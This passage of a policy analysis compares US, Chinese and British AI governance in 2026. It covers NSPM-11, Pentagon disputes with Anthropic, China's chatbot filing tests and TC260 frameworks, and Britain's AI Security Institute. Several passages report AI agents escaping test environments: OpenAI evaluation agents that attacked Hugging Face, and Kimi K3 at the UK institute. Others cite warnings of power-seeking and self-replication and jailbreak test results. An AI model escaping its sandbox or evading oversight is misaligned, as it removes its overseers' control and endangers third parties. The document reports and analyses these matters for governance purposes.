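Both sides made a safety argument. Katsas took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic feared that an unreliable model could direct a weapon at the wrong target. The appeals court had to decide whether the department had enough grounds to exclude a supplier, and that decision does not settle whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough to control weapons.

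The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, which follows from Starr's view that society's decision-makers should choose how much risk to accept. A private company that vetoes a lawful use makes part of that choice for them. But the decision-makers need to know how large the risk is, and the developer often knows its model's weaknesses best. After this dispute, other suppliers may hesitate to ask for contract limits on uses affected by such weaknesses.

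### NSPM-11: speed and assurance in one order

Trump settled the question of control in the government's favour on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Several of its orders to speed up adoption have the same deadlines as orders to make adoption safer.

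| Deadline | Orders on speed | Orders on assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" | Adopt only AI designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| 90 days (3 September) | Plan for access to advanced computing | Update Directive 3000.09; issue a policy for AI in national security systems |
| 120 days (3 October) | Change procurement to bring in new models from several suppliers quickly | Submit standard test methods and a strategy for managing AI risk |

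The assurance terms are clearly defined. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working outside the conditions it was designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system. None of the definitions includes a number, so they describe what a test should examine but don't set a risk threshold.

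The schedule also favours speed. The requirement to adopt models without delay took effect four months before the standard test methods were due for review. A planned AI test range depends on money from Congress. Agency heads are accountable for both adoption and its safety, and the memorandum names no independent official who can block the deployment of a model that fails a test.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing a tool during an operation. It may also delay the repair of a dangerous fault, since the developer would need approval for any substantial fix, and the length of the delay will depend on how quickly officials can give it.

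Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, apart from exceptions of up to a year. Most readers connect this penalty with Anthropic. But the policy also includes the assurance pillar, so an agency could in principle apply the penalty to a supplier that kept delivering unreliable systems.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz judge this mixture differently. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government no longer controls the core technology and is trying to obtain by contract the trust it cannot get by building models itself. In his reading, speed and safeguards are both required. Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition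 of the contract. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wants Congress to put the main elements into law.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity between the administration's policy and Biden's than the White House admits. He approves of a chain of command in which people stay responsible for AI, but doubts that readers will trust this administration to apply it. Such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and Horowitz thinks the White House has shown little belief in limits on its own power. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

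Other assessments of the memorandum are harsher. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, and the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) regards the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. Nguyen's reading fits the text better than either of these. Horowitz's doubt is about what officials will do, and the first test of that with a set date was the directive on autonomous weapons.

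### The overdue directive and a new command

The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have completed one internally. In July, Tan (2026) had argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a modest update, because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

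Meanwhile the department has changed how it expects to use such weapons. In April the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says that humans currently start each action, while the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. The doctrine also raises the possibility that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress will require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

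On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The staff preparing it report directly to him. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists their milestones, which include guidance on careers in robotics by 4 December, talks with Congress by the end of the year, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones do not include a revised Directive 3000.09. The planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

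Who will test the new command's weapons is also undecided. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. Testers inside the command would understand how its units fight and could give quick feedback, but they would also work for a commander whose task is to field large numbers of machines. That makes the independent test office, which Hegseth has just cut in half, more important.

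### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, also has deadlines, but its work is less directly military. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one American Science and Security Platform.

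The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 90 days to identify the computing resources. Within 120 days it had to choose initial data and models, and within 240 days to review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments. After 270 days, on 21 August 2026, it was to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge.

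These deadlines leave more room for caution than the Pentagon's. The Department of Energy must try to show that the platform works on one problem, and the order sets no date by which scientists must be using each new model. The order also calls for annual reports on scientific results as well as the platform's operation.

The safety provisions are mostly about security. The Energy Department must follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and set procedures for vetting the platform's users and outside collaborators. These measures address theft and misuse but do less to prevent accidents, such as an AI agent misreading a result and ordering a dangerous experiment, which an authorised user could set off unintentionally. The order sets no separate reliability test for such agents, so safety depends largely on the laboratories' existing procedures. The department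 both promotes the programme and regulates safety at most of its own laboratories.

Genesis is also becoming part of the military programme. In his January memo, Hegseth promises to support the platform and use it for military work, and NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through Genesis. A tool that scientists have checked for research use could then reach users who have less time to repeat a result.

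### The case for speed

Supporters of faster adoption think that inferior technology is the greater danger, and the war in Ukraine gives them evidence. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Troops who lack defences against drones can die while officials complete a review, and those deaths should count as much as deaths from a faulty system.

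Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in September 2026. His memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The services may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while they finish the paperwork. A delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

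This is a better-designed way to go faster than January's general attack on blockers, because it keeps the test, removes duplication and ties the approval to a particular system and use. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, while ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty for one who approves it, so an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve.

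Hegseth also argues that people learn by using a technology. In his January memo, he asks for feedback from operators within days and treats early failure as a way to improve. This is sound for office software, where a clerk can spot a bad summary and report it the same afternoon, but in targeting, nobody may be able to check whether the people in a destroyed building were the ones the system had identified. Replacing models frequently is also a problem, because soldiers who have learned where one version fails may have to start again with the next.

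The race argument also depends on who is ahead and by how much. Hegseth wrote that the United States must build on its existing lead in military AI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader choose more safety, so a country that is ahead has some time for testing. That time may be short if the lead is small or rivals would close it during any delay, but Hegseth's memo does not say how large the lead is. NSPM-11 adds, without presenting evidence, that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

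### Has the race lowered defence standards?

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that treating AI development as a race damages the security it is supposed to protect. They begin with the risk thresholds that engineers developed for nuclear and other dangerous systems during the Cold War, drawing partly on Starr's work. Defence systems must still meet such standards. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, for example, engineers classify a hazard by its severity and probability, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

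Khlaaf and West argue that the AI companies and safety organisations that have set their own, weaker thresholds cite an arms race and speculative existential dangers to justify accepting more risk from present systems. These groups also replace established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones, a practice Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism". In their view, the military then adopts models that would not pass the assurance it demands of other equipment, which makes its own systems less safe and easier to attack. Khlaaf and West want general-purpose models to meet the existing standards like any other component.

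Hegseth's memo fits this account well. It asked officials to accept "imperfect alignment", a vague term from AI research, without stating how often systems might fail, how serious the failures might be, or who should take formal responsibility for the risk. He cited the race as the reason.

The events of 2026 fit less well with the role Khlaaf and West give to companies. Anthropic insisted that its technology was too unreliable for a military use, and the government, its customer, demanded the freedom to decide. Other suppliers may have encouraged this pressure from the government, but a theory that puts most of the responsibility on industry cannot explain why the state punished a company for being more cautious.

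Not all of the department's standards have fallen. In August 2026, while the department was still under orders to move faster, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved new rules for writing software with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. These rules are close to what Khlaaf and West ask for.

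The evidence indicates that the race has given officials a reason and new powers to accept more risk, particularly where a requirement is set by policy rather than law. It does not show a general collapse of standards. Established engineering rules have survived in at least one area where the department already had a strong tradition of review. Whether officials have lowered the threshold for a particular weapon depends on the waivers they grant and the test results they accept.

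### What deployment has shown so far

There is little public evidence of results compared with the number of orders, and the clearest information is about availability. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives staff access to commercial AI models, with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth said the following month that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would be added. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* puts the workforce the site should serve at more than three million.

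In its launch announcement for GenAI.mil, the Department of War promised free training and claimed that checking answers against Google Search greatly reduces the risk of invented information. The department is promoting the tool, and search results can be wrong. It would be useful to measure how often staff act on false answers in their normal work, though this is harder than counting users.

The record on combat use is even thinner. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that human judgement would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. NDTV also mentions an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but reports no link between the strike and AI. If AI contributed to a mistaken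 attack, investigators would need to know which model produced the recommendation, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to question it.

Davies's software rules provide part of such a record. Teams must document the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, so that others can trace a fault to its source. A similar record for targeting systems would show whether faster adoption had made operations more accurate or only faster. People outside the offices that Hegseth judges by speed would also need to see it.

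## China: AI development and security as joint goals

The Chinese government steers AI mainly through planning. Party leaders set national goals, ministries turn them into targets, and provinces and cities compete to meet them. Most of the firms that build the models are private, but the government invests in some of them and decides which of their products the public may use.

### Plans, targets and local competition

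The State Council, China's cabinet, set out in its 2017 AI plan to make the country a global AI leader by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats China's 2025 policies as a continuation of that plan.

The most important of these policies is "AI Plus", which the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target "penetration rate" for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and every region and department must produce "tangible results".

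Ministries have added their own targets. In *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by the American research centre CSET, they plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, extends this approach to 2030. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counts 30 mentions of AI. It finds that AI is more prominent than in the previous plan and that the emphasis has moved from frontier research to productive use. Much of the wording comes almost directly from AI Plus. The plan calls only briefly for "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence.

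Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI remarkably subdued for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. This supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The schedule pressure on officials comes more from adoption targets than from a deadline for overtaking the United States.

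Local leaders feel this pressure most directly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, describes how cities offer AI firms office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. City leaders' superiors assess them on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability.

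The first three measures reward expansion. An AI accident would count against a local leader mainly if it led to job losses or unrest, and the leader could protect a record of stability by either preventing the accident or concealing it.

State money creates another conflict. In AI Plus, the State Council promised more public funding, government purchasing and long-term investment ("patient capital"). Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are also seeking shares in start-ups, and that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is now partly state-owned. A government with a stake in a developer benefits when a model succeeds, but its regulators may have to refuse to approve that model for public use.

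### Which goal wins

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). An official told to balance development with *anquan* could therefore be expected to stop hackers, remove banned political statements or prevent a medical system from recommending the wrong dose. These tasks need different experts and tests.

EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* gives the formula as "Ensuring both development and security". Officials are to strengthen security while developing the economy, and to develop it in a secure environment. The same chapter still describes economic development as "our central task".

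Formally, nobody has to choose between AI development and security, but the two can conflict in practice. Suppose a city has promised to introduce an AI diagnostic tool this year, and its hospitals need six more months to test it. The city's leader can count the hospitals that have adopted the tool, but the policy of pursuing both goals doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

When development and security conflict, development has the advantage. In its AI Plus policy, the State Council set numerical targets for adoption but none for safety. The safety section calls for work on opaque models, fabricated information and biased algorithms, as well as monitoring and emergency response. Elsewhere, the State Council asks officials to allow more trial and error in AI applications.

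The order of priorities is clearest in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. Although its subject is safety, the framework gives development and security equal weight and names the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority". It treats risk prevention as the starting point and the end goal.

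Regulators have also relaxed rules that firms would find hard to follow. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules under which developers would have had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version called for effective measures to improve the data. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that, in the 2026 rules on human-like AI services, regulators also dropped requirements that would have been difficult to apply at scale, though they strengthened the protection of children.

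Officials are more cautious when a mistake could embarrass the state. The Five-Year Plan calls for faster innovation with AI in power systems and energy exploration, but for a "safe, prudent, and orderly" approach to language models in government work. Similar caution would also make sense in power systems, where an error could leave people without electricity.

### What a firm must do before a public release

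China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Firms whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to most general chatbots.

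TC260 set out the tests in a 2024 technical document. A national standard covering the same subject took effect in November 2025.

1. The firm checks its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It prepares a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and at least 2,000 test questions, covering 31 kinds of risk. It also collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
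3. It tests the model. At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.
4. It writes up the results, or hires an outside assessor to do so, and submits them to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there review the application and may question the model themselves before they send it to the CAC.
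5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the firm can open the service to the public. It must then handle complaints, stop illegal output and correct the model. A firm that builds on a model already on file can use a shorter registration process.

The limit on refusals is meant to stop firms from passing the safety test with a model that avoids every question about Chinese history or politics. Such a model would be of little use to the public or for government propaganda.

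The CAC can therefore block a public chatbot before anyone uses it, and it does not report to the company that wants to launch it. The United States has no general equivalent for civilian models. But the CAC answers to the same leaders who set the adoption targets, and outsiders cannot easily find out how often it refuses a filing or why.

A pass mark of 95% refusals may be good enough for offensive jokes but too low for instructions on making a weapon, because a determined user can keep rewording the question. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

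The filing process also begins late because the Interim Measures do not cover research or internal use. A firm can build and test a dangerous model before it has to file anything. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A filing rule like China's would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not offered them to the public.

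### Political content and other dangers

The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the government or divide the country. Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list has no separate category for loss of control or help with biological weapons. TC260 told developers to watch for these as longer-term risks but did not set a pass mark for them.

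The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into China's technical standards for generative AI. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that they paid little attention to misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry, and that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities.

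The skills and staff needed for content control may help with other problems. A firm that already has test questions, filters and a team to update them could use the same methods to block advice on weapons. These methods are much less useful against an agent that finds a way out of its test environment, because it can do this without writing a forbidden phrase.

Chinese experts describe these dangers in more detail in TC260's frameworks than in the filing rules. In the first framework, published in 2024, they warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains that Framework 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

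Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, also covers the effect of AI on jobs and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, regards this as a significant change in the risks that Chinese experts consider. The framework includes a system for grading risks, which each sector's regulator is supposed to adapt to its own field.

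In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds separate guidance on agents and warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement. It asks whether people could lose the ability to predict and control the speed and direction of progress.

How seriously the government takes this is harder to judge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the possibility of losing control of advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The report predates the incidents of mid-2026. In July, President Xi Jinping called for constant improvement of measures to prevent loss of control, in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes.

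Some Chinese analysts want the rules to change accordingly. A researcher at a state think tank argued in a Global Times opinion article (2026) that governance should move from reviewing content to controlling access to dangerous capabilities. He proposed outside evaluations, spot checks by regulators and compulsory filing for major models, and warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. His proposal would address much of what the present tests leave out.

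### What the other measures bind

China has no comprehensive AI law. The measures that deal with wider risks differ greatly in legal force.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments (December 2024) | 17 companies, voluntarily | Promises to set up safety teams, test models and be more open about safety |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Nobody directly | Lists of risks, ways to grade them and recommended precautions |
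| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Its AI clause adds no duties for firms | State support for AI research, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Agent developers, though a mandatory technical standard is still in preparation | Better means to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| Rules on human-like services (in force July 2026) | Firms that offer AI companions and similar services | Duties to protect users, and a ban on virtual partners or relatives for minors |

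The Carnegie Endowment points out that Framework 2.0 could show which standards or regulations will come next. It may also affect how officials use their existing powers. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on a news site for overseas Chinese, Beijing law professor Wen Yuheng likewise explains that its successor, Framework 3.0, is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure a company against it. A cautious firm may then treat the guidance as a rule, while a firm under commercial pressure can wait until an official objects.

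The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is mainly a statement of policy, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* confirms. The industry commitments also have little legal force. China Daily reports that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated them, but alliance membership does not give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release.

The rules on human-like services are the narrowest of these measures and among the few with clear prohibitions. They deal with emotional dependence and harm to children, which a weak model can cause as easily as a powerful one. In Concordia AI's reading, the government still encourages AI companions in principle.

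Stronger rules for agents may follow. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer extract of the Reuters report, quotes Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, who believes the planned agent standard would be the world's first mandatory one. Under the May policy, users should also keep the final decision. Agents are useful largely because people do not approve every step, so firms will need to know which decisions users should keep.

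### Open-weight models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. After an accident, a developer cannot recall weights from everyone who has a copy, the way it could withdraw a chatbot. Whether the government permits these releases is therefore a good test of how much risk it will accept for the sake of development.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July the company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within a day overtook a leading Anthropic model on a coding leaderboard. The next day, Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, and in the same speech warned about the pace of AI.

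In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, the China scholar Graham Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of Kimi K3 and two other leading models an unacceptable risk. China benefits considerably from open models, which put its technology into products around the world and may win it goodwill. Webster's inference is reasonable, but it does not establish whether officials tested the models for dangerous capabilities or simply saw no reason to intervene.

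The balance between development and security may be shifting. Company leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close their models, although news reports at the time said the government was considering limits on exporting advanced ones. China has since introduced AI export controls, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open weights. Such controls can protect a national advantage without making models safer for people in China.

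### Drexel and Kelley's warning

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argued that a serious AI accident was most likely to happen in China. The essay opens with Chernobyl as an example of an accident whose risk people overlooked because they were worrying about nuclear war.

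In a survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute this optimism to "disaster amnesia". Censors limit news of accidents, so the public cannot press for reform and companies face few consequences for unsafe work. They argue that public anger had a limited effect on safety even after the Wenzhou train crash of 2011.

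Their second argument is that a country trying to catch up has more to gain from taking risks than the leader does, and that China's government has caused disasters before by demanding rapid progress. The worst was the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise, in which an estimated 30 million people starved to death.

Lastly, they expect the government to handle an accident badly, because officials who report bad news may lose their jobs. The authorities hid the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 for about four months. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed evidence that contaminated blood was spreading HIV, and at least one million people became infected.

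Drexel and Kelley also anticipated two objections. The first was that China regulates AI more than America does. They replied that many of China's rules serve to control information and keep companies obedient. The second was that China was behind in the most powerful AI. They replied that Chinese engineers could copy or steal foreign models and remove the safeguards.

The claim that an AI accident would do more harm in China has better support than the claim that one is more likely there. In both the SARS outbreak and the HIV scandal, officials hid a danger that had already appeared. They could have the same reasons to stay silent about an AI system that was spreading errors through hospitals.

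The first claim needs a comparison of accident rates, which the essay does not provide. Its examples are all failures, and several, such as the one-child policy, were deliberate government programmes with terrible results. Drexel and Kelley leave out sectors that improved, such as Chinese aviation. The survey measures public optimism, which is little evidence of how careful engineers are inside AI companies.

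### How the argument has aged

Their reply on regulation describes the rules of 2023 better than those of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found a significant shift in how China's AI community viewed safety, and Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month. Government frameworks now cover weapons, loss of control and agents. But most of this work remains advisory, and the strictest checks before release still concern content.

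Research does not always change what companies do. Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with the rules and already consider those rules a burden. Some told him that American limits on chip exports make this worse, because a firm short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. They have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because safety tests use the same scarce chips as training.

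Chinese AI companies are showing signs of more voluntary caution. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletters covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance (TikTok's parent company), and steps to limit the use of Kimi in cyberattacks. A company can reverse these choices when a rival gains on it.

The argument that China is behind is much less reassuring now. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Foreign companies can now copy and alter Chinese models as easily as Chinese engineers could alter foreign ones, so an unsafe release may cause its first accident outside China.

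The best-known AI accident of 2026 so far involved American agents, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate it. The accident weakens the idea that openness and a free press are enough to prevent such failures, but it does not show that Chinese companies have had fewer. If censorship hides accidents, as Drexel and Kelley believe, few Chinese accidents would become public whether China's safety record is good or bad.

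### What tests of Chinese models have found

Independent tests avoid part of this problem, because an outside laboratory can examine a model regardless of what its developer discloses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that, when it used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although an agency of a rival government may have reasons to publicise it and the DeepSeek model is now old.

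Chinese testers have also found weaknesses. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Concordia AI tests leading models from China and elsewhere. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models can raise such an index even if their developers have become more careful, and the trend is not specific to Chinese companies.

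Chinese policy papers discuss loss of control over AI, and a test of a Chinese model has now provided an example. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models had escaped from tests too, so this is evidence of a shared technical problem more than a particularly Chinese one.

China also has its own growing system for testing models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains that the academy would issue certificates and publish results. But companies with weak models have little reason to register, so good results from those that volunteer may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

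### Military AI

According to Janes, a defence information company, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems.

Much less is public about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) checks that these systems work. General regulations on testing military equipment, in force since 2022, require performance tests, trials under combat-like conditions and further assessment once units have the equipment. The PLA does not publish test reports comparable to those of the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI systems fail trials or whether commanders can field systems that have failed.

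*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) gives a partial view, drawn from Chinese defence journals. Contributors to these journals, many of them connected to the PLA, worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. The engineers' published concerns are evidence of a questioning attitude, but the articles don't show whether anyone with authority acted on them.

In September 2026 China's deputy representative to the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But China's formal position leaves its own forces considerable freedom. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate in effect and able to develop beyond human expectations. A weapon that could be switched off would not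 fit that description, even if it chose its own targets and often chose wrongly.

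## Britain and the AI summits: from safety to growth and security

No British-owned company builds the most advanced AI models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The government therefore has less control over the pace of development than Washington or Beijing, and it has tried to gain influence by hosting international talks and testing other countries' models. Ministers put safety first in 2023 and growth first in 2025, then returned to safety after the incidents of 2026, but they kept their testing institute throughout.

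### Bletchley and the first institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but accepted no limits on development. A smaller group of governments and leading companies also agreed that governments should help test models before release.

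Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time, building on a taskforce that had started with £100 million. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the institute a broad remit, from weapons and loss of control to effects on society such as bias and discrimination.

In 2024 a committee of MPs found that, despite the testing agreement, the institute could not get access to some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

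Under Sunak, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* argued for future binding requirements on developers of the most capable models. But a House of Lords committee thought that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety and should do more to promote opportunity, according to SCL, a technology law society. The turn towards growth therefore had support in Parliament before the government changed.

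### The growth plan and the new name

Labour took office in July 2024 and proposed AI legislation that month. In January 2025 it published its main statement on AI, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with its response to the recommendations. The government promised to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to support "national champions". In the foreword Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". He wanted Britain to export AI breakthroughs instead of importing them, a more commercial aim than the American goal of dominance.

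Matt Clifford, who wrote the recommendations, had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. By September 2026 he had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

The growth plan kept the institute, and the government agreed to fund it. The government also agreed to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and to establish the institute as a statutory body, created by an act of Parliament, which would have made it harder for a later minister to close.

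In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the science committee in a letter that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. The ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That was true of most of its work, but bias had been part of its remit in 2023.

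### Did the work change?

The institute's published tests covered similar dangers before and after it was renamed. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above this trend.

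Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit. The clearest additions were a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse and a stronger emphasis on national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The partnership could also serve safety testing, since defence scientists know how to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

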